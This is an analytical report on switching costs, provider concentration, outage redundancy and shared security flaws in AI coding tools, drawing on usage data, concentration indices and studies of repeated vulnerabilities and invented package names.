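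How much work approval takes depends heavily on how the customer buys. A bank that buys Claude through its cloud company has already approved that company as a seller, so if it wants another model from the same company, it may have to review only the model. This makes it easier to change models but can tie the bank more closely to its cloud company.

Contracts hold a customer for a fixed time. Suppose the team of 100 developers commits to spend $240,000 with a provider over a year in return for a discount. If it leaves halfway through, it still owes $120,000, as much as the rest of the move would cost. It owes nothing more once the year ends, so a rival has its best chance of winning the team at renewal. A discount that grows with volume also discourages a team from splitting its spending between providers, because it may not reach the threshold with either. Large customers negotiate these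 terms in private, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much they matter. Smaller customers on monthly subscriptions can leave within weeks, though some subscriptions do not work in a rival's harness.

Developers also learn what a model does well, how to phrase a request and how closely to check the result. They have to relearn some of this when they switch models. The tools are growing more alike, which reduces the retraining. For example, Codex has adopted much of Claude Code's plan mode, in which a developer approves a plan before the agent changes any files. Many developers already use more than one tool, so a team that switches may already have someone who knows the new one.

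### What customers do

Usage records can show whether customers switch, but they rarely show why others stay. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) found frequent turnover among both the leading models and the companies that make them, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. According to the longer working paper of the same name (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the ten leading models of December 2025 had about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, up from about 30% in September. None of them had been released by February.

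Much of this movement between models stayed within one company. Among programmers, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7, Claude 4 and Claude 4.5 as Anthropic released them. New versions of Claude Sonnet drew most of their users from older versions and had little effect on other companies' models. But programmers also changed companies, and Anthropic lost its lead among them after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025.

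Demirer and colleagues also examined business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using a single model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than 50% in mid-2025. Most firms with two or more models still concentrated over 90% of their use on one, though a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15%. The researchers conclude that most firms using multiple models were experimenting.

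These figures are for models, not providers, and OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time. A firm that used two of OpenAI's models would count as having several, while a firm that used one OpenAI model on Azure and Claude on Amazon would count as having one. The data are therefore weak evidence of whether firms kept a second provider. A firm that had compared several models and found a clear favourite would also put 90% of its use on one.

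*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by OpenRouter's own staff and two people from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, grouped each model's users by the month they began and tracked how many stayed active. Most groups shrank quickly. The exceptions included people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% of whom were still active in the fifth month. The paper attributes this to a "glass slipper" effect, in which the first model that can do a particular job wins users who then build their systems around it and have little reason to leave.

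The explanation is plausible, but the retention figures do not establish it. Even in these unusually loyal groups, about 60% of users had left by the fifth month. Some of them may have just moved to the same company's next model, which would count as leaving. Those who stayed may simply have preferred the model. Some users of DeepSeek's models left, tried alternatives and came back, which suggests that switching was fairly easy for them in either direction.

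Weak responses to price are also poor evidence of switching costs. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model priced 10% lower was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, but a cheaper model may also be a worse one. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-source model. When one of them cut its price by 10%, its traffic rose by slightly more than 10%. Many customers still did not move to the cheapest host, although they had no prompts to rewrite and could reach every host through the same OpenRouter connection. Speed and reliability may explain some of this, and inattention may explain more.

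### The $25 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to put a value on everything that keeps users from using cheaper models. On OpenRouter, closed models (those whose makers don't release the weights) handled about 80% of the tokens in 2025, and their average price was six times that of open models. New open models typically matched the best closed ones on standard tests within three to six months.

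Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which a user chose a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on these tests. They calculated that moving to the open model would have saved users $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of what customers spent through OpenRouter. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, so they scaled the result up using three estimates of the market's total size. They estimated unused savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year, and their preferred figure was $24.8 billion.

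The scaling assumes that the other 99% of the market behaves like OpenRouter's users. The comparison also assumes that test scores capture what matters to a customer. If a closed model is more reliable on long coding tasks in a way the tests miss, staying with it is reasonable. Nagle and Yue say they cannot separate switching costs from trust in a brand, wariness of foreign models or ignorance of the alternatives. OpenRouter customers can change models by changing a name in their request, which takes almost no technical work. Their reluctance to switch must come mainly from something else, such as prompts fitted to the old model, trust or real differences in quality.

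Usage has since shifted toward other models. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. This share is not directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80%, which covers all closed models. The market grew so fast that the four companies' own traffic nearly tripled over those six months even as their share fell. Customers evidently gave most of their new work to other models.

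### Why OpenRouter is a poor guide to large companies

OpenRouter attracts customers who want to choose among many models, so its data probably make customers in general look more mobile than they are. Large companies often buy directly from a model company or through their cloud account at negotiated prices. OpenRouter's data leave out those purchases, as well as work done on a Claude Code or Codex subscription. A start-up that outgrows OpenRouter and signs a contract with Anthropic would appear in the data as a lost Claude user.

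OpenRouter's records cover only requests to models, so they cannot show how long a bank's security review took, how many hooks a team had to rewrite, or whether a volume discount stopped a move that the developers wanted. The Azure records come from businesses, but they cover only one cloud company, during a period when it offered little besides OpenAI's models. A good test would follow large companies that tried to change providers, including those that gave up, and record the time and money they spent.

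### The case that switching is easy

For one developer with one project, switching providers can plausibly take less than a day. The developer installs the new harness, signs in, lets it import the old settings and sessions, and copies the instruction file. Codex's rapid spread in the first half of 2026 would be hard to explain if new tools took months to adopt. But Claude Code also spread quickly in that period, so many developers who took up Codex may have kept using their existing tools as well.

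Companies have also switched providers. Some left Cursor when it raised its prices. Taboga cites a report that Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Savings that large can cover the cost of rewriting many prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues found that capable new open models could win substantial traffic within weeks, which they take as a sign of "low switching friction".

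Some software now makes the harness itself replaceable. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI inside its own interface. Omnigent, which the data company Databricks released in June 2026, works with eleven suppliers' harnesses and lets a user switch between them mid-session, though parts of its interface work only with Claude Code or only with Codex. A company that adopts such software also comes to depend on it, although Omnigent's code is open.

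Coding agents can also do much of the migration work, such as converting settings, rewriting hooks and running hundreds of test tasks against a new model. Agents now handle these long, repetitive jobs well. A team can ask the new provider's agent to read the old setup and produce its equivalent. If this halved the $120,000 cost of moving in the earlier example, the highest price that the current provider could charge a team planning 12 months ahead would fall from $300 to $250 per developer per month. Better agents would then weaken their makers' hold on customers, at least for the technical part of the move.

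An agent can do more of the work of switching providers if the team has good tests. It can adjust a prompt until the tests pass, but a team without good tests has no quick way to tell whether the new model works as well as the old one. An agent also can't approve a supplier or end a contract early. A bank may be able to convert its files in an afternoon and still wait months for its security reviewers and lawyers to approve the new provider.

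## Concentration among providers

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms supply a market, whether or not customers can move between them. Even a team that can leave its provider needs another one to switch to. Two companies now receive most of what businesses spend on AI coding products, but measured concentration depends on whether one counts users, tokens or money.

### The concentration index

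Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Four firms with 25% each score 2,500, but if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the score is 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is four for the even market and just under two for the uneven one. The merger guidelines that American antitrust agencies issued in 2023 class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

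The score also depends on which layer of the market one measures. Suppose four code editors each have 25% of customers, so the editor market scores 2,500. If all four get 80% of their model use from one provider and 20% from another, the model market scores 80² + 20², or 6,800, equivalent to about one and a half equal firms. Customers can choose among four editors, but an outage at the larger model provider would disrupt all of them.

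### Shares of users and spending

Many developers in the JetBrains survey use several tools, so the shares of the seven products listed earlier add up to 110%. Rescaling them to 100% gives an index of about 2,100, and including smaller tools would lower it.

The spending estimates come from *2026* (2026), an annual report on business use of AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, whose AI budgets together exceed $4 billion, and on a bottom-up market estimate. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic looks dominant. It estimates business spending on AI coding products at $34.0 billion, which is an annual rate as of September, not total spending for 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that Claude Code and Codex accounted for $24.0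 billion of this, up from about $1 billion a year earlier.

Independent coding companies such as Cursor and Cognition took the other $10.1 billion. They pass part of it on to model providers, so the two leaders probably have a larger share of the underlying models than of the products. But some of the money goes elsewhere. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on the Menlo Ventures report, notes that Cursor has built on a Chinese open-weight model.

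The ranking changes again for the platforms on which companies build their own agents. In an August survey of 162 companies by the news site VentureBeat, OpenAI's was the most common main platform and Anthropic's was well behind (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). A company that builds on Google's platform can still run Anthropic's Claude, which Google resells, so a provider can be weak in platforms but strong in models.

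| What the shares measure | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using each coding tool at work, May–July 2026 (JetBrains) | Claude Code 39%, Copilot 21%, Codex 16% | At most about 2,100 |
| Business spending on coding products, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Claude Code and Codex, 70% together | At least about 2,500 |
| Business spending on model APIs for all purposes, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | About 4,100 |
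| Companies' main platform for building agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | At least about 1,800 |

The figure for coding products is a minimum because it assumes that Claude Code and Codex split their 70% evenly, and any other split would raise it. The API figure is the most useful for judging dependence on model providers, though it covers more than coding. A year earlier, Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for an index of 2,800 to 2,900. The market has gone from the equivalent of three and a half equal-sized providers to about two and a half.

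### Why tokens and money disagree

Providers' shares of tokens differ greatly from their shares of spending, and they vary widely between sources. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 23% of the traffic on OpenRouter in July 2026, while Menlo Ventures estimates that closed models handled 81% of American businesses' tokens in September. The two estimates cover different customers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. Seven in ten OpenRouter accounts use at least two providers, so the Menlo Ventures figure is the better guide to large companies.

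Menlo Ventures also finds that open-weight models handle 19% of businesses' tokens but receive only 4% of their spending on models. Price explains the gap. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the same report, gives an average price per million tokens of $0.13 for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, businesses would pay $2.47 for 19 million open-weight tokens and $56.70 for 81 million closed-model tokens, so open-weight models would receive 4.2% of the total.

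Over the year to September 2026, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% because their average price fell to about a third of its earlier level. Competition among hosts pushes the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of running it, while a closed model's maker and its chosen resellers face no such competition.

Spending better measures what a provider earns and can invest in its next model. Token usage is closer to the amount of work that would stop if the provider disappeared, though only roughly, because token counts differ between models and much of an agent's traffic is history it has already sent.

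### Turnover among models and among providers

Leading models lose their position quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter each week from February 2024 to October 2026. It focused on "frontier" versions, those among the most capable tenth of available models when they arrived. Counting from its fourth week on sale, the median frontier version lost half its share of the platform's revenue within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty, and about 96% within a year. Shares of tokens used for programming halved in nine weeks, while shares of tokens used for translation did not fall.

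A model version can lose share without losing much revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, and the median frontier version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than in its fourth week. Customers were still moving work away from older versions. Zhang and colleagues found that, in 277 applications that use OpenRouter, older versions lost share inside each application at about 5% a week.

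The researchers explain the speed with a formula for how fast a version's share declines, θ × (1 − s) × g, where g is how fast the models in use are improving, s is the version's average share, and θ is how strongly buyers respond to differences in capability. In programming θ is about 3, so a model gets about twenty times the share of an equally priced model that is one standard deviation less capable. Models used for programming improved by about one standard deviation a year, and s was small, so the formula predicts a loss of about 6% a week, compared with a measured loss of about 8%. The formula was close to right on average across the twelve kinds of use the researchers tested. A version therefore loses share mainly because newer models are better, while its own capability stays the same.

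In Zhang and colleagues' main estimate, newer versions from other companies took about four fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year, and newer versions from the same company took 10% to 14%. This estimate assumes that a new version draws customers from all existing versions in proportion to their shares. When the researchers let a new version draw more heavily on its own company's older versions, the same-company figure rose to about a third, but rivals were still the main cause of the loss.

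Some users switched models without switching companies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025. Four weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost three quarters of that share.

The same few providers can keep the market even when customers often switch models, so rapid turnover among models is poor evidence that the market is open to new providers. Suppose two providers take turns releasing the best model, with a new release every three months, and all customers move to it at once. Each model loses all its customers after three months, but over a year each provider has the whole market half the time, and no newcomer gets in.

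Providers keep their positions much longer than their models do. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release put a company ahead of its main rivals, its lead in capability shrank by 40% to 50% a year, but its extra revenue did not measurably decline within a year. The Menlo Ventures figures fit this pattern. In a year when individual models lost nearly all their share, Google's share of business API spending fell by more than half, but the money went to the two largest providers and the index rose. Zhang and colleagues also expect large companies that have tested and integrated a model to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

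### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models could reduce the leading providers' hold on the market if they were good enough to replace closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude unreleased models, so the gap to the best existing models is probably larger.

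The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. When Kimi K3.1 Pro became available in October, it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which cost twice as much (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

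Open-weight models are further behind the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the general gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Its separate cybersecurity comparison, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. That result dates from October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

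Companies that want the newest model have few providers to choose from. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models. A company that can accept a three-month-old model has a wide choice of hosts, which matters for planning a fallback. But three months is a long time in this market, since a frontier model's share of programming work halves in nine weeks.

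According to 岳, Chinese companies receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open-weight models, with Kimi at 61%, DeepSeek at 15%, GLM at 11% and Qwen at 3%. Meta's Llama has 7%. These shares give a concentration index of about 4,100, the same as for business spending on model APIs as a whole.

A concentration index based on makers overstates the power of open-weight companies, because many hosts can sell the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an index of 2,020 for requests for open-weight models made in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that compares hosts. That figure counts two groups of DeepSeek models separately. Together they had 57% of requests, so an index by maker would be at least 3,300. Yet 23 of the 29 hosts on AI Ping offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, so a customer who lost one host could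 have gone to another, though the hosts differed in speed, reliability and how much text they accepted.

### Few suppliers or captive customers

Suppose two providers each serve 500 of 1,000 software teams, and any team can switch within a day at almost no cost. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 5,000. Neither provider has much leverage, because a team that disliked a price rise would leave, although two sellers could more easily raise prices together than ten could. But if one provider fails, its 500 teams stop work until the other takes them on, which requires it to double its capacity. This example therefore supports the claim that concentration creates single points of failure much better than the claim that it gives providers leverage. It only partly supports the claim about safety decisions. Withdrawing a dangerous model would do customers little harm, so officials would have less reason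 to hesitate, but the provider might still hesitate because it might never get those customers back.

Suppose ten providers each serve 100 teams, and moving costs each team $120,000. The index is only 1,000, but as in the earlier example, a provider can charge up to $300 per developer per month when its rivals charge $200. Each provider has leverage over its own customers even though none dominates the market. If one fails, its 100 teams are severely disrupted and may take months to move, but the other 900 carry on working, and the remaining nine providers need only 11% more capacity to take on the 100. If a provider found its model dangerous, customers who could not switch quickly would also press it to keep the model available.

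Spending on coding models looks more like the two-provider market, and developers who pay by the month can switch providers almost as easily as the teams in that market. Large companies are closer to the captive teams, because security reviews and contracts make switching harder and most of these companies rely on one main model.

Switching between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, however easy, does not protect a customer from the American government, because all three are American companies and must obey American law. Together they receive 95% of business spending on model APIs, so grouping suppliers by country would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 9,000.

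## Single points of failure

The usual remedy for a single point of failure is a spare, but a spare does not help in a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly independent components together. A software team with accounts at two AI providers, for example, may lose access to both if the providers rent the same data centre and it goes down.

A backup provider also helps less with repeated mistakes than with outages. If a model has put the same mistake into thousands of programs, the mistake remains no matter how reliably the model runs, and a second provider reduces the harm only if its model makes different mistakes.

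### What a second provider adds

A provider that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If a team has two such providers and their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes.

Real outages are not fully independent. Reliability engineers often assume that a fixed fraction β of each component's failures hits all the components at once. If each provider is down for a fraction q of the time, two providers are down together for βq + ((1 − β)q)² of the time, where the first term is shared outages and the second is separate outages that happen to overlap. With q at 0.5% and β at 10%, both providers are down for roughly 4.6 hours a year, of which 4.4 hours are shared outages and about 11 minutes are overlaps.

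| Share of outages that hit every provider | Time a year with both of two providers down | Time a year with all of three providers down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 1% | 0.7 hours | 0.4 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 25% | 11.1 hours | 11.0 hours |

A third provider helps only when separate outages at the first two happen to overlap, so it barely improves availability once a tenth of outages are shared. A team in that position gains more by choosing providers that have less in common.

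The table's figures also hold only if the team can switch instantly. If the average outage lasts two hours, 44 hours of downtime is 22 outages, and the other provider is still running in about 20 of them. A team that needs half an hour to switch each time loses about ten hours a year, more than twice what it loses when both providers are down. The instruction files, prompts and approvals that tie a team to one provider can slow the switch, so the team has to prepare them for the other provider before an outage.

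Published uptime is often better than 99.5%. In early September 2026 OpenAI reported 99.94% for Codex, 99.97% for its APIs and 99.26% for ChatGPT, equivalent to about 5, 3 and 65 hours of disruption a year. ChatGPT's figure is lower than that of any of its sixteen components, so it probably counts any time when at least one of them was failing. The figures are averages over all models, subscription tiers and types of error, so a single customer may have a much worse year.

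### What failed in 2025 and 2026

Many outages are partial. For 37 minutes on June 16, 2026, about one in ten requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed, and requests to Opus 4.8 then failed at the same rate for another 80 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). A person in a chat window would resend the request. At that failure rate, an agent that makes 50 requests in a row would finish without an error in only about one in 200 tasks. If its harness tries each request up to three times, about 95% of such tasks would finish, provided that each attempt fails independently.

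Other incidents affected more requests or lasted longer. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records 2 hours 46 minutes of errors across the company's models on August 24, and a later Anthropic notice with the same title records 80 minutes on September 22. Sometimes a component other than the model fails. When Codex went down on September 25, OpenAI told customers within about twenty minutes that signing in with an API key would restore access, according to Prismix's *Issues with Codex* (2026). This suggests that sign-in had broken while the models were still running. Four days later, Anthropic fixed one fault in 36 minutes, but another still kept many customers from signing in or starting new Claude Code sessions. In *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), Anthropic advised people who were signed in not to sign out.

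The longest entries in outage trackers can overstate how long a service was unavailable. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage* (2026) lists a Claude incident from October 7 to October 13, but Anthropic had published neither the cause nor the products affected, so the entry does not show that Claude was down for six days. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) lists 115 hours of trouble, which began with a fault that stopped some new users from signing up with an Apple account on a phone. The entry also includes a short spell of model errors two days later and a fault that kept Claude out of meetings. The well-documented failures of AI services in 2026 lasted up to about three and a half hours. The longest loss of access came from a government order that suspended two Anthropic models for more than two weeks in June.

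Codex had a similar long entry on November 25 and 26. IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI Codex problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) combines a fault in ChatGPT and the cloud version of Codex with a separate one in Codex's code reviews and merges on GitHub, for a total of nearly 26 hours. OpenAI linked the review and merge failures to a disruption at GitHub itself, according to outages.live's *OpenAI* (2026). A team that had switched from Codex to Claude Code that afternoon would still have needed GitHub to merge its changes.

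Cloud and network companies are shared components as well. On October 20, 2025, a fault in the address records of one Amazon database service disrupted the company's main cloud region, in Virginia, for about fifteen hours. On November 18, 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. For about three hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, so a team that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both.

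It is less clear why ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of September 3, 2026. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's account. OpenAI had a routing error from 14:43 to 15:17 UTC that kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended at 16:16 UTC. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 3, 2026* (2026) puts its start at 13:26. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

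Coincidence is an unlikely but possible explanation. If each of the three were down 0.5% of the time, independently, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year, and 34 minutes of shared downtime would take about 500 years to accumulate. At 2% each, it would take about eight years. But providers can fail together without sharing equipment, because demand peaks at the same hours for all of them and customers who lose one provider send their requests to another.

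Faults also start inside a provider's own systems, and these would not affect a rival. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents in services that run large language models into infrastructure failures, model configuration errors, failures of the software that runs the model, and operational failures. Of these, infrastructure failures are the most likely to affect several providers.

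### Delayed work and stopped services

Status pages count failed requests, so they do not show how much engineering work an outage stops. For the team of 100 developers used in earlier examples, 44 hours of downtime a year would include about ten working hours if it fell evenly over the week. Developers can review code, plan or write code by hand during an outage, so suppose they lose half their output. The team would then lose roughly 500 hours a year, or a quarter of one person's working year. If every outage came during working hours, the loss would be about one person's working year, or around 1% of the team's work. The team can make up some of the lost work later.

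A production outage is usually far worse than losing access to a coding agent. If an online shop with a tax bug cannot reach its coding agent for three hours, it charges the wrong tax for three more hours, but if its checkout fails for that long, it loses the orders. The difference is smaller if the shop has built a model into its product, for example to answer customers' questions, because an outage at the provider then stops part of the shop immediately.

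Development and production also merge when a company uses agents to run operations, such as watching its servers, restarting the ones that hang and undoing bad releases. If the agents stop, the servers keep running until something goes wrong, and then nobody responds unless someone who knows the system is on call. In August 2026, Anthropic graded its own work and found none that ran without people, so even a very heavy user still had staff who could step in. Staff gradually lose that ability if they stop practising.

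Provider outages can also delay urgent repairs. A security hole in a live system has to be closed within hours, and a team that can no longer do the work by hand needs its provider to be available during that time. If a company runs its online shop in the same cloud region from which it buys Claude, one outage could take down both the shop and the agent it would use to fix it.

### One mistake in many programs

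Suppose 1,000 shops each need a payment page. If different programmers write the pages and 2% of the pages have a serious flaw, about 20 shops are at risk, mostly from different flaws. If instead one model writes all the pages, with a 1% chance of making a serious flaw that it repeats on every page, the expected number of flawed pages falls to 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 shops have the same flaw. Farmers face this risk when they plant a single variety of crop, and researchers call the equivalent in software and decisions algorithmic monoculture.

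Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do damage even without a rare disaster. They modeled firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. For example, with invented numbers, suppose two firms choose in random order and both want the one outstanding candidate. A shared algorithm picks that candidate 60% of the time, and when it overlooks them, it doesn't pick them as its next choice either. Each firm's own evaluator picks the candidate only 40% of the time, but the two evaluators err independently. One of the firms then hires the candidate 60% of the time if they share the algorithm and 64% of the time if they use their own evaluators.

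If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the candidate 60% of the time. If both use their evaluators, the figure is 64%, because the firm that chooses last gets a fresh opinion on anyone the other has missed. Yet neither firm will give up the algorithm alone, even though they would do better together if both did. Its own chance of getting the candidate would fall from 30% to 28% if its rival kept the algorithm, and from 48% to 32% if its rival used an evaluator.

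The loss in this example is small, consistent with a later reply. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. Neither model transfers directly to code, because shops do not compete for one good payment page. Code review is a closer parallel. A reviewer adds most when their blind spots differ from the author's, so a model that checks its own code is likely to add less than an equally skilled outsider.

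In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models repeat the same security flaws. They had six models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, build 1,050 web applications, and checked the code with two automatic scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep. For each model, they listed the flaws that the scanners tended to find behind each visible feature, such as a login form or a file upload. Their measure of how often the same feature came with the same flaws ranged from 31% for Grok to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro.

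They then used the lists as an attacker might, on applications that had not been used to make them. Someone who can see only a site's features can look up which flaws to expect. CodeQL found at least one of the predicted flaws in 69% of applications, compared with 10% for the same number of random guesses. With Semgrep, the figures were 72.5% and 20%.

The same experiment gives some idea of how much a second provider would help. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong model's list, they predicted roughly 46% of an application's flaws, down 16.4 percentage points from roughly 62%. Each model tends to produce some flaws of its own, but most of the predictive power remained. The researchers also checked a sample of the scanners' findings by hand and judged 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's to be insecure patterns, though attackers cannot always exploit such patterns.

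A much smaller study, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), found heavy overlap between the flaws in code from different products. It gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for three office scripts, which were to collect prices from websites, send emails and sort files. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and found 17 kinds of flaw. Nine appeared in code from all three products, and 14 in code from at least two. The review was limited to five flaws per script and found five in every one, so the counts cannot show which product is safest. Each product wrote each script only once, and one model did all the reviewing, so any tendency it has to report certain flaws may make the results look more alike. Copilot has also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so comparing it with ChatGPT is a poor test of whether independent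 products share flaws.

Invented package names are a cleaner measure, because anyone can check whether a package exists. Programmers install shared components by name from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it, which is called slopsquatting. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 40,000 programming questions and checked every package name against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist.

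All five models invented the same 104 names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different names they invented, but accounted for 2,699 of about 6,400 mentions of invented names, or 42%. The most frequent names tended to come from all five models, though most names came from only a few. Churilov suggests that the models learned the shared names from the same public tutorials or overextended the same naming conventions. Either way, a customer who changes provider keeps much of the risk.

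Running a model in-house does not remove it either. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own machine. The models invented names in 0% to 10% of routine coding tasks and in 40% to 73% of tasks designed to elicit invented names.

Attackers have so far made little use of these names. Churilov's list of universal names was accidentally public for six months. In that time, somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. The groups are so small that this comparison would have missed an increase unless the rate reached about 10%. One of the unpublished names carried malware, and the models still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. The models in these tests could not look packages up, though many coding agents can.

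Flaws do not seem to spread simply because a model reads bad code. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, tested six models with insecure examples and with repaired ones. The insecure examples raised the rate of flaws by only 1.0% to 5.5%, too little to distinguish from chance, and the baseline rate was already 45%. When an agent writes flawed code in a badly written project, the flaws may therefore come mostly from the model rather than the project.

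None of these experiments included code written by people for the same tasks. The results show that models repeat mistakes across projects and providers, but not whether they do so more than programmers, who also copy from the same tutorials and forget the same checks.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Much of the world's software relied on shared components long before AI wrote any of it. The programming language PHP, for example, runs on the servers of a large majority of websites, including those built with WordPress. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10 and reports that details leaked before the planned announcement. Amazon recorded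 an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies had seen other attempts.

AI is unlikely to have written these flaws, since the developers had to repair four release lines of PHP and the oldest dates from December 2022, before coding agents were in use. So common-cause failure on this scale does not require a dominant model provider.

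A flaw that AI models repeat across many programs is harder to fix everywhere than a flaw in a shared component. When PHP has a flaw, its maintainers publish a warning and a fixed version, and each site has to install one update. When a model has written the same unsafe login form into many programs, nobody has a list of them, and each owner has to find and fix the flaw separately. However, the copies differ in detail, so one automated attack is less likely to work on all of them. A team that has an agent write a small function instead of installing a shared package also relies on one fewer shared component.

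Models also find flaws. The Next Web reported in October that researchers discovered the PHP holes in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that such tools increasingly find unknown flaws in code that experts had already tested heavily, but it also cites evidence that models' repairs are inconsistent and sometimes introduce new problems. Repairs can fail whoever writes them. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

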